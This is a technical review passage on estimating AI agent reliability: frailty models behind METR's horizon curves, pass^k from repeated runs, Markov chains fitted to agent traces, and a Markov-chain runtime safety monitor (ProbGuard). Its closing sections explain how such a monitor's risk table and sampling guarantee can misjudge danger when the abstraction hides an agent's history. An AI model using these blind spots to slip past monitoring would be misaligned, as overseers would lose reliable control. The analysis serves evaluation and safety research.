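Zhao accepts that the curve declines in the way these fits describe but objects to the conclusion about individual tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. For very short tasks, the hazard read off the pooled curve is the average, 0.55. It falls to 0.36 at one hour and 0.11 at five hours, because by then almost all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks.

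The agent's hazard on a hard task is the same in the fifth hour as in the first, but an analyst who sees only the pooled curve would infer that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. For an operator who can't tell the two kinds of task apart, long survival is still a good sign, because it suggests that the current task is easy. Demographers have known this effect since the 1970s and call the hidden differences "frailty". Zhao works out exactly what this effect allows for a horizon curve.

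In the frailty model, the agent completes task i, of length t, with probability

p_i = exp(−Z_i·(t/s)^k).

The frailty Z_i is larger for tasks on which the agent is more prone to fail. The exponent k is the shape of the hazard within a task, whereas κ described the pooled curve. Averaging over all tasks of length t gives the success curve:

S(t) = E[exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)].

METR's curve with slope β is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). To see which values of k could have produced it, set s = h and write u for (t/h)^k. The two expressions agree at every length if

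E[exp(−uZ)] = 1/(1 + u^(β/k)) for every u ≥ 0.

So the problem reduces to finding a distribution of Z with this property.

- If k = β, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + u), and an exponential distribution with mean 1 satisfies the equation.
- If k is greater than β, a Mittag-Leffler distribution satisfies it. Its tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, which amounts to a substantial share of tasks that the agent almost never completes.
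- If k is less than β, no distribution works. The slope of the left-hand side at u = 0 is minus the mean of Z, and the right-hand side has a slope of zero there. The mean would have to be zero, and the agent would never fail.

The success curve therefore gives only a lower bound on k. For a fitted Weibull curve with shape κ, k can be κ or anything higher. For example, κ = 0.6 is compatible with a within-task hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and Mittag-Leffler differences between tasks, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53.

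The curve can show whether the hazard rises or falls only if β is above 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In that case, k must be above 1, so the hazard must rise. No slope could establish that the hazard falls, however precisely METR measured it.

### What a second run adds

If β = 0.8, then S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8). Within-task shapes of 0.8, 1 and 2 all reproduce this curve exactly, each with its own distribution of frailty, but the three shapes differ in how often two runs of the same task both succeed.

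If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the probability of two successes on task i is p_i², which is exp(−2Z_i·(t/s)^k). The factor of 2 can move inside the bracket, because 2·(t/s)^k equals (2^(1/k)·t/s)^k. Averaging over tasks then gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t).

In a Weibull model with shape parameter k, succeeding at two runs of a task is as hard as succeeding at one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), the factor is exactly 2, because two one-hour runs expose the agent to the same risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises during the task (k > 1), doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so the factor is less than 2.

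At t = h, where a single run succeeds half the time, the formula gives 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)). The last column of the table shows why the difference matters to an operator. It is for a task that one agent has a 50% chance of completing, assuming the task can be split in half between two fresh agents with a perfect handover.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Both of two runs succeed, at t = h | Two runs are as hard as one task this many times as long | Success if two fresh agents split the task |
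|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 0.33 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 1 | constant | 0.36 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | rises | 0.43 | 1.4 | 71% |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Agreement shows that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty, and such differences flatten the pooled curve. The curves for individual tasks must therefore be steeper than the pooled curve, and a steep enough curve for one task means that its hazard rises. In the extreme case, where the agent either always or never completes each task, pass^2 would equal the single-run rate of 0.5.

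The gaps are small compared with the noise in a typical evaluation. With two runs on each of 200 tasks of length h, the standard error of the pass^2 estimate is about 0.034, and the difference between k = 1 and k = 2 is 0.066.

Zhao also shows that a one-sided test does not need the Weibull form. The hazard within a task can follow any pattern, provided the pattern is the same for all tasks apart from the multiplier Z. If the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, two runs must be at least as hard as one task twice as long. A factor reliably below 2 would therefore be evidence against both constant and falling hazards, but a factor above 2 would not prove that the hazard falls throughout.

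### Repeated runs in METR's data

METR has published run-level data in two releases, one for each version of its task suite. The two versions share 155 tasks, so the second release is not an independent replication of the first. For each AI model, Zhao fitted METR's curve to the single-run success rates, then kept its slope and shifted it along the task-length axis until it matched the rate of double successes. The size of this shift, in doublings of task length, estimates 1/k. A shift below 1 indicates a rising hazard, and a shift above 1 indicates a falling one. Zhao computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping over task families.

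None of the 626 intervals for 1/k, computed from all pairs of runs, lay wholly above 1. They covered up to 33 AI models and about a dozen ways of selecting or weighting the tasks. Most of the intervals reuse the same runs, so their number overstates the evidence. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling hazards, not as proof against them.

In the first release, the strongest AI models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, departed further from a constant failure rate. All five (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had intervals entirely below 1. When only pairs of runs from different batches were used, the estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.43, equivalent to k between about 2.3 and 4. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, which makes two runs about as hard as one task 1.2 times as long. The fitted slopes for o3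 and GPT-5 were also slightly above 1. Under the frailty model, a slope above 1 is enough to imply a rising hazard, though Zhao gives no interval for the slope.

In the second release, nine of the ten strongest AI models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all tasks. None of the ten did with only the tasks for which METR had timed people, and none of the six with enough data did with only the tasks whose length an expert had estimated. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median of 1/k over all eligible AI models was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones, although fewer AI models qualified for the last.

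Zhao gives two possible reasons, that the mix of tasks changes with task length and that the human times contain errors, but could not confirm either. Random error in the recorded times raises 1/k, and METR's expert estimates are noisier than its timings, so error may explain part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.98. Such error would not explain why both subsets give higher values than the full set.

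Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's separate analysis of the same runs found a result in the same overall direction. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao points out that the frailty model predicts a ratio of 4^(1/k), so the measured ratio implies that 1/k is about 0.6.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

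The derivation of pass^2 assumes that runs are independent. If a tool server goes down for an afternoon, every run launched that afternoon may fail, and the agreement between them would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore also used pairs of runs from different batches, with batches separated by gaps of more than an hour between start times. The five results from the first release still held. In the second release, only five of the strongest AI models had enough such pairs, and three of their intervals lay below 1.

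A direct comparison of agreement within and between batches found no clear difference, but the test was weak. When simulations included an excess correlation of 0.1 within batches, the test detected it at most 13% of the time. Raising the estimates to 1 would require a much larger correlation, of 0.57 to 0.77 in the first release and 0.26 to 0.65 in the second. Pairs from different batches can still be affected by a fault that lasts for days.

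The estimate also assumes that frailty has the same distribution in short and long tasks. This may not hold for METR's suite, because its shortest tasks take a single step and many of its longest are machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the single-step tasks did not change the number of intervals below 1 in either release, but that does not establish the assumption for the remaining tasks. A further assumption is that any dependence of the number of repeated runs on difficulty is the same at every task length. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, this dependence changes with length, and the estimate is 1.73 when the true value is 1. Outcomes alone can't show whether METR reran tasks selectively.

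The rate of success on all three of three attempts (pass^3) provides a partial check on the model as a whole, because it should follow the same curve shifted by a factor of 3^(1/k). The two estimates of 1/k differed significantly for 3 of 31 AI models in the first release and 5 of 20 in the second. Only one of these eight was among the strongest AI models.

The log-logistic form of the success curve can be tested because the curve is observable. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the form is not quite right, though this matters little for the strongest AI models. When Zhao dropped all tasks under 8 minutes, four of five intervals in the first release and nine of ten in the second were still below 1. But when Zhao let the curve take any decreasing shape, every interval contained 1, so the evidence for rising hazards depends on a formula that fits the data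 only approximately.

The last assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. Without it, k can't be interpreted as describing how the hazard changes during a run. METR's data can't test this assumption because METR never observes one task at two lengths, and an eight-hour research problem is unlikely to be eight one-hour problems in a row. If the assumption is dropped, k > 1 shows only that the risk of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a task takes humans. That could happen even if agents fail at a constant rate within each task, provided that longer tasks are harder per minute.

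Zhao's paper is a preprint, and its author discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. The argument that the curve does not determine k is short enough to check by hand. The estimates from METR's data need more caution, because they depend on the code as well as on these assumptions.

### Varying the length directly

Experimenters can avoid the prefix assumption by making the same task longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave AI models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an integer between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn involves the same operation. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its own previous total correctly, so an early mistake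 did not automatically make later turns wrong.

The AI models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Their accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. If accuracy per turn were a constant p, a model would get through ln 0.5/ln p turns without error half the time. That would be 69 turns at p = 0.99, and Qwen3-32B's result would mean an accuracy below 95.5%.

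Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. AI models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

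If a single wrong total counts as failure, every run that has not yet failed has a correct history, so only the effect of length can raise its hazard. Self-conditioning then lowers the average accuracy per turn but doesn't affect when the first error occurs. In tasks that tolerate some mistakes, self-conditioning also raises the hazard, because a harmless error makes a later fatal one more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such studies, makes a related distinction between the marginal hazard, averaged over all surviving runs, and the hazard of a particular run given its history.

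Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped models without this training, but telling them to check their previous answers did not reliably help. The shape of the hazard on the same task can therefore change with how the model was trained and what the harness keeps in context.

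Other controlled experiments also find that errors become more frequent in longer runs. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to repeat one operation N times, such as replacing letters by a rule. The probability of a perfect sequence fell faster than exponentially with N, as it would with a rising hazard, and they rejected the hypothesis that errors were independent for every model and task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measures three parts of a long task separately. Errors in recognising duplicates rose with the length of the run, processing of the current input stayed roughly stable, and a running counter produced no errors. Part of the rise occurred because later steps required the model to remember records over longer distances. Accuracy at a fixed distance did not decline, so the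 model did not get worse at steps of the same kind.

In more realistic work, agents can succeed on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent calls to software services, and on each segment of a chain separately. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments on average, so independent failures would give about 35% success on a chain of 20. The observed rate was 72.7%. The scoring explains some of the difference, because it checks only the final segment and the earlier results that later ones depend on. Success is also correlated within a session, so an agent that handles the early segments tends to handle the later ones. This is again a mixture of easy and hard cases, which raises success on long chains even if the hazard doesn't fall within any given chain.

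Evidence from ordinary logs is harder to interpret for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they concede that deciding which steps were correct is subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs in which, after an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, the chance of another departure was 22.7 percentage points higher, controlling for the AI model and the task. The review accepts comparisons that hold the model and task fixed, and experiments that inject errors, as evidence that one error makes another more likely. It warns that in most other data, a difficult task may cause both errors.

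Zhao recommends combining the two approaches by running agents repeatedly on nested prefixes of realistic tasks, with injected errors in some of the runs. If an agent completes the first half of a task with probability 0.9, a constant hazard implies a probability of 0.81 for the whole task. The comparison involves a single task, so differences between tasks can't distort it. A rate below 0.81 could still mean that the second half is harder, and experimenters would need to reorder the parts, where the task allows it, to find out.

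## Markov chains fitted to agent traces to estimate reliability

METR's success curve and the hazard models built on it use only the lengths and outcomes of runs. Logs also record the steps within each run, and a Markov chain is the simplest model that uses them. It describes a run as a sequence of states, such as planning, calling a tool or handling an error, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) presents TraceToChain, a pipeline that fits such a chain to an agent's runs, tests the fit and calculates the agent's reliability from the fitted chain.

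They give the example of a company whose refund agent succeeds on 72% of single attempts at τ-bench. The company wants to know how often the agent would succeed with a higher step limit or with a fallback search tool, and how the pass^5 figures on its internal dashboard relate to the mean time between failures that reliability engineers use. It can't answer these questions from the success rate alone. With a fitted chain, it can answer all three without running the benchmark again, but the answers are only as accurate as the chain.

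### From steps to states

TraceToChain first turns each step into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, fixed rules record the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code. A language model can instead encode the text of the agent's reasoning. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, choosing the number of groups that gives the clearest separation, and each group becomes a state. Success and failure are two further states, both absorbing, which means that a run ends when it reaches either one.

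The rest is counting. If agents left state i a total of c_i times, and c_ij of those times went to state j, the estimated probability of that transition is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2),

where m is the number of groups. Without the added numbers this would be c_ij/c_i, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The addition, called Laplace smoothing, keeps the model from treating a transition as impossible just because no logged run made it. It matters most in rare states. With five groups, a state that agents left 10 times without once failing gets a failure probability of 1/17, or 6%, which comes entirely from the smoothing. After 1,000 departures without a failure, the figure is 0.1%.

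The pipeline gives an interval for every probability, and some are wide. In a chain for ReAct, a common design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, the estimated probability of going directly from "wait" to success is 5.7%, with an interval from 0.7% to 15.3%. The intervals include the uncertainty from having a small log, but not the uncertainty about whether the chain has the right form. METR's bootstrap similarly leaves out uncertainty about whether the logistic curve is the right model.

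### Reliability within d steps

Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between the states that are not absorbing, and r the column of probabilities of going from each of them straight to success. The entry of Q^t in row i and column j is the probability that a run starting in state i is in state j after t steps. Adding up all the powers gives the fundamental matrix

N = I + Q + Q^2 + … = (I − Q)^(−1),

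whose entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. To succeed within d steps, a run must spend some number of steps from 0 to d − 1 in these states and then go to success. If it starts in state s, the probability of this is row s of

(I + Q + … + Q^(d−1))·r = (I − Q^d)·N·r.

Tran-Truong and Le write the probability of success within d steps as R(d). With no limit on steps, it becomes R∞, which is row s of N·r. The mathematics comes from a 1960 textbook by Kemeny and Snell, and engineers have applied it to ordinary software since 1980. Tran-Truong and Le call R(d) the "reliability decay curve", a name taken from *Beyond pass@1* by Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), although R(d) can only rise as d grows.

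An example agent has two states, working and repairing. From working, it continues working with probability 0.5, starts repairing with probability 0.25, succeeds with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.05. From repairing, it returns to working with probability 0.5, continues repairing with probability 0.25 and fails with probability 0.25. For a run that starts in the working state, the row of N is (3, 1), so the agent spends an average of three steps working and one repairing. Its chance of success is 3 × 0.2, or 60%. The chance of success is 47% within 5 steps and 57% within 10, so raising the step limit beyond 10 would add at most three percentage points.

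The chain also predicts the effect of local changes. Suppose a fallback tool prevents half of the failures during repairs and returns those runs to the working state. Recalculating N gives a success rate of 69%. This assumes that the rescued runs are as likely to succeed as any other run in the working state. If agents fail during repairs mainly on hard tasks, the rescued runs will succeed less often and the prediction is too high. Tran-Truong and Le recommend using such calculations only to decide which changes to test in a new benchmark run.

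### Checking the order and the time to success

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. One tests for memory, by comparing the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The second-order chain can't fit worse, because it includes the simpler one as a special case, so the comparison uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which charges for extra parameters. With ℓ for the log-likelihood and k for the number of parameters,

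ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

and the first-order chain passes if this is positive. With five groups of steps, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain 150. The log-likelihood has to rise by more than 120 nats before the check rejects the simpler chain.

The other check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the number of steps successful runs took with the distribution the chain predicts for successful runs. The chain passes if the p-value exceeds 0.05. Because the test leaves out failed runs, a chain could pass with the wrong overall success rate, as long as the successes it predicts take the right number of steps.

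Tran-Truong and Le tested both checks on simulated data. They generated 30 sets of 300 runs from a true first-order chain, and the combined rule accepted all 30. They also generated 15 sets from a chain with second-order memory, which had a weight of 0.6 in the transitions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of these, while AIC rejected all of them, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310. The time to success is a single number per run, and a chain with the wrong transitions can still reproduce its distribution. The simulation doesn't show how weak the memory could be before AIC missed it.

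### Validation on simulated runs

The main validation covers seven "frameworks" named after well-known agent designs such as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and used it to predict R(d) for the other half. The largest gap between predicted and observed R(d) was 0.053, the median gap was 0.048, and the lowest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.78.

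Tran-Truong and Le simulated these runs instead of collecting them from agents. For each framework, they defined an absorbing Markov chain based on MAST, a published classification of failures in multi-agent systems, and generated 400 runs from the chain. They represented each state by a vector with a little random noise and cut about 5% of the runs short. The data therefore came from a process with exactly the form that the pipeline assumes. All runs for a framework came from the same chain, so task difficulty did not vary between them. The states were also easy to recover, because the noise would have had to reach almost nine standard deviations to make one state look like another.

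This exercise could have exposed errors in the code or the formulas, but it revealed none. Tran-Truong and Le say it does not prove that the traces of working agents are Markov. Their other case studies are also synthetic. One uses transition matrices derived from MAST's published summaries and gets success rates from 6% for ReAct to 45% for Toolformer, which they offer as an illustration. Another uses invented chains for SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software issues), τ-bench and AgentBench. They leave the raw trajectories of SWE-bench and τ-bench for future work because those would first need stable definitions of step features.

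Even as a test of recovery, the validation could not have detected small errors. With 200 held-out runs, chance typically produces a largest gap of around 0.05 between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would have detected only gaps above about 0.10, even if all 200 runs had succeeded.

The p-values are also misleadingly high. When a model is exactly right, an exact test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so seven of them would all be 0.776 or higher only about once in 35,000 attempts. These are probably so high because the times are whole numbers of steps, while the usual formula assumes a continuous quantity. For whole numbers, the formula gives p-values that are too high, so the test rejects wrong models less often than it should. Even from an exact test, a p-value of 0.78 means only that the data don't contradict the chain.

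### Easy and hard tasks in the same chain

If every attempt is an independent draw from the chain, pass^k is R∞^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − R∞)^k. Tran-Truong and Le present this as unifying the usual measures, since all of them then follow from one distribution of success times.

Suppose instead that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. The pooled success rate is 60%, so a chain that treats attempts as independent predicts a pass^5 of 0.6^5, or 8%. The true value is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.3^5, which is 30%. The chain overestimates pass@5, predicting 99% when the true value is 92%.

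TraceToChain's two checks may both miss this error. Suppose a run on either kind of task has a 25% chance of ending at each step, and the two kinds differ only in how often a run ends in success. A chain with a single working state then predicts R(d) = 0.6(1 − 0.75^d), which is exactly right for a randomly chosen task at every d. A second-order chain fits no better, and the successes take the predicted number of steps. The chain would pass both checks with any amount of data, because they test runs individually and the error concerns several runs of the same task.

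Tran-Truong and Le cover this case in a separate theorem. If repeated runs share a hidden condition ξ, such as the difficulty of the task, and succeed with probability p(ξ), then

pass^k = E[p(ξ)^k] ≥ R∞^k,

with equality for k ≥ 2 only if p is the same under all conditions. They propose the gap between the measured pass^k and R∞^k as a sign of hidden heterogeneity, and advise inspecting the runs when it is large. In the example the gap at k = 5 is 0.22. At k = 2 it equals the variance of the success probabilities, which is the τ² in Milletarì and Kundu's formula for sampling error. The gap does not reveal its own cause, as a shared prompt template or cached results can produce one too. TraceToChain's rule for accepting a chain doesn't include it, so a chain can pass while the gap is large.

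Measuring the gap requires repeated runs of each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses them to separate tasks that an agent solves every time from those it solves only sometimes. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 19.5% of runs. It failed every time on 83 tasks and succeeded every time on 10. If every task had the same 19.5% success rate, the agent would have failed all eight attempts on about 23 tasks, and its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a given task would have been about two in a million.

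A test for dependence between successive runs can miss differences in difficulty between tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports such a test for 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition. The correlation between one run's failure and the next never exceeded 0.055, and allowing for dependence would widen the confidence intervals by at most 7%. This is good evidence against outages or other faults that affect several runs in a row. But if easy and hard tasks come in random order, successive failures are uncorrelated however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

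### Memory in real agent traces

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test on real traces. They reduced each message in a run to a label such as "search" or "edit" and used the last label as the state, so their model is a first-order Markov chain. For three datasets, they estimated the conditional entropy of the next label, which is the average uncertainty about that label given the preceding ones.

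| Traces | No context | Last step known | Last two known | Last three known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (synthetic coding tasks) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

If a first-order chain were correct, knowing the steps before the last one would not reduce uncertainty about the next. On SWE-agent, the second-to-last step removes another quarter of the uncertainty, and on SWE-smith it removes another eighth. The increase for Mind2Web must be estimation error, since more context can't raise the true average uncertainty. Cho and colleagues conclude that the preceding action mostly determines what an agent does next. This fairly describes the first drop in uncertainty, but the further drops show that a first-order chain is misspecified for the coding agents.

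A model with longer memory also predicted held-out runs better than the first-order chain did. On SWE-agent, the chain had a loss of 1.07 bits per step, compared with 0.69 for a logistic regression that also used the last seven steps. The figures for SWE-smith were 0.64 and 0.46. On ATBench, a set of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe, the loss fell only from 1.24 to 1.16. Some of these gains may come from the different fitting method rather than the longer memory.

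TraceToChain's AIC check could easily have missed the memory in SWE-agent. These traces have about 24 kinds of step, so a second-order chain has 13,800 more free probabilities than a first-order one, if every pair of states counts as a context. The check would reject the first-order chain only if the second-order chain raised the log-likelihood by more than 13,800 nats. At 1.06 bits per step, the first-order chain's total loss over 300 runs of average length is less than 13,800 nats, so AIC would keep it on a log of that size even if a second-order chain predicted every step perfectly.

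Merging the steps into five or six groups, as TraceToChain does, makes the penalty small, but merging the states of a first-order chain usually produces a sequence that isn't a first-order chain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an example of what a coarse label can hide: edits by GPT-4 in SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A chain can represent this difference if it has separate states for editing after a success and after a failure, but a single editing state averages over it.

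The labels omit other information entirely. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 runs in which a coding agent had to find the files relevant to a software issue. The file paths the agent had just seen in its tool output were the best guide to its next action. The researchers also replayed runs from intermediate points and found that the uncertainty in the results depended mainly on the task and much less on the step.

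To estimate reliability, a chain has to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, and Cho and colleagues found mixed evidence that it can. On every dataset, their chains allowed at least 99.7% of the transitions in held-out runs, but this score predicted failure no better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.5. Comparing how well each run matched the transitions typical of successes and of failures gave an AUROC of 0.63 on SWE-agent. Features such as message length and error rate in each state raised the figure to 0.81. On SWE-smith, the transitions alone and those features both gave about 0.71. Basing the anomaly scores on two preceding steps instead of one lowered the average AUROC by 0.021.

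The extra steps of context improve predictions of the next action but not predictions of failure, at least in this test. An operator who wants R(d) may therefore be able to tolerate a chain that leaves out some memory. Ignoring differences between runs is more serious. A single chain blends two groups of failed SWE-agent runs, one that got stuck, often in a loop of edits, with an average length of 99, and one that mostly submitted a wrong solution, with an average length of 29.

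Such a blend can also look like memory. If some runs are prone to loops and others are not, two edits in a row are evidence that the run is prone to loops. A third edit is then more likely, even if each kind of run follows its own first-order chain. An analyst therefore can't tell from a rejection by AIC whether to add earlier steps to the state or to fit separate chains to different kinds of run. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) instead uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects the chance of success. Tran-Truong and Le suggest the same kind of model for traces that fail their checks.

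In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks got longer. From these outcomes alone, they infer that errors at different steps are positively correlated. But at a given error rate per step, positive correlation makes success on long tasks more likely, as with the chains of service calls in *APIFlow-Bench*. An error rate that rises with length, or longer tasks that are harder at every step, would explain the decline better.

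Two other papers tested sequences in conversations or inside AI models instead of agents' steps. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined whether a behaviour in one turn of a conversation makes it more likely in later turns. The latest turn had by far the largest effect, but those two and three turns back still mattered. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) sorted models' reasoning into hidden states and found that a first-order chain was preferable to a second-order one in most runs. It also used the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation, which requires the matrix of two-step transition probabilities to equal the square of the one-step matrix. The reasoning sequences satisfied this more closely than shuffled copies did. This shows that order matters, but not that one step of memory is enough, and the method that produced the states had already assumed a first-order chain.

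Repeated runs of the same task can help an analyst separate memory from differences between tasks. The analyst fits transition probabilities to each task separately and checks whether the step before last still improves predictions on held-out runs of that task. If the improvement disappears, it came from differences between tasks. If it remains, either the agent's earlier steps matter or runs of the same task differ in a way the log doesn't record. Eight runs per task, as in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, would leave very few observations of most transitions, so the comparison needs many more runs or a model that shares information between tasks.

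## A fitted Markov chain as a safety monitor

TraceToChain uses its chain to calculate how often runs succeed. A monitor can also use a chain during a run to estimate the risk of a violation and intervene before it happens. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presents such a monitor, called ProbGuard in the 2026 revision.

### From a safety rule to a table of risks

TraceToChain finds its states by clustering similar steps, but ProbGuard takes them from the safety rule. One rule in the paper is that a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen longer than a time limit T while the stove is on. It has three yes/no conditions, or predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so k predicates give at most 2^k states. Here that is at most eight, one of which is the violation. This method, called predicate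 abstraction, discards everything else about the agent's situation, including its instructions and what it has done so far.

The designer also specifies which transitions are possible. Like TraceToChain, ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing, but applies it only to these transitions, so an impossible one, such as a broken plate becoming whole, keeps a probability of zero. If the designer wrongly rules out a transition, it also gets probability zero, even if it appears in the log.

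The risk x_i of ever reaching the violation from state i satisfies

x_i = Σ_j P_ij·x_j,

where P_ij is the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j, x = 1 in the violation state and x = 0 once a run has ended safely. This is TraceToChain's calculation with violation in place of success. ProbGuard solves the equations with PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, and stores the results. During a run it looks up the current state and intervenes if the predicted probability of staying safe, 1 − x_i, is below a threshold θ. A higher θ is therefore stricter. The whole monitor amounts to a table with one risk for each abstract state, and the risk is the same however the agent got there.

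The 2025 version illustrates this with a fork and a microwave. The two predicates are that the fork is in the microwave and that the microwave is on. In the fitted chain, one transition out of the starting state has a probability of 31/184, or 17%. With that many observations, the standard error is only about 3 percentage points. The risk of the fork ending up in a running microwave is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. If the user tolerates a risk of up to 5%, ProbGuard lets the agent start but intervenes when the fork goes in, two steps before the violation.

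In the stove example, the predicted probability of staying safe is 0.86 when the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. This is below the threshold θ of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds an alert to the agent's prompt containing the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent still chooses its next action. ProbGuard can also halt the run or call in a person.

Some rules depend on past events, such as a rule that a car must start moving within 10 seconds of a light turning green if nothing is in the way. ProbGuard handles these by adding a countdown to the state, so the state records the history the rule mentions. It still omits any other history that affects the agent's behaviour.

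### What the sampling guarantee covers

Wang and Sun prove that ProbGuard's estimates are "probably approximately correct" if the log is large enough. Write M for the true chain and M̂ for the fitted one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|P_M̂(safe) − P_M(safe)| ≤ ε.

The proof shows that, after enough visits to every state, all the estimated transition probabilities are probably within ε/B of the true ones. B, the conditioning number, limits how much these errors can grow when the long-run risk is calculated from the chain. Multiplying ε/B by B gives the stated bound.

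Small errors in a fitted Markov chain's transition probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated risk. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying in its current state, a 0.05% chance of moving to a violation and a 0.05% chance of ending safely. Its risk of eventually reaching a violation is 50%. If the fitted chain instead has a 0.07% chance of a violation and a 0.03% chance of a safe ending at each step, the estimated risk is 70%. Errors of 0.02 percentage points in the two transition probabilities cause an error of 20 percentage points in the risk.

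In the household chains, B ranged from 1 to 481, and a guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the driving chains, where the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, B was between 10 million and 100 million. Wang and Sun therefore dropped smoothing for driving and accepted a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario. They acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee and say they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful anyway.

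An ε of 0.1 is also coarse for this purpose. With θ at 0.9, ProbGuard wouldn't intervene at a predicted risk of 5%, but the true risk could be 15% without breaching the guarantee.

The larger limitation is the assumption, in the first line of the proof, that a Markov chain over the same abstract states governs the agent. If that assumption holds, the guarantee covers sampling error. Wang and Sun acknowledge that it does not cover misspecification from an inadequate abstraction. If the agent's behaviour depends on something outside the predicates, there is no true chain M over those states, and more runs only bring the fitted chain closer to the average transition frequencies in the log.

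### One state with two histories

Suppose 1,000 logged runs each pass once through the state in which the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen and the time limit hasn't passed. In 900 of them the agent is still cooking. In the other 100 it has finished cooking and forgotten the stove, and is about to start a job in another room. No predicate records whether the cooking is finished, so both cases belong to the same abstract state.

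| History | Runs | Violations | Actual probability of staying safe | Chain's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still cooking | 900 | 18 | 98% | 92% |
| Finished, stove forgotten | 100 | 62 | 38% | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 92% | 92% |

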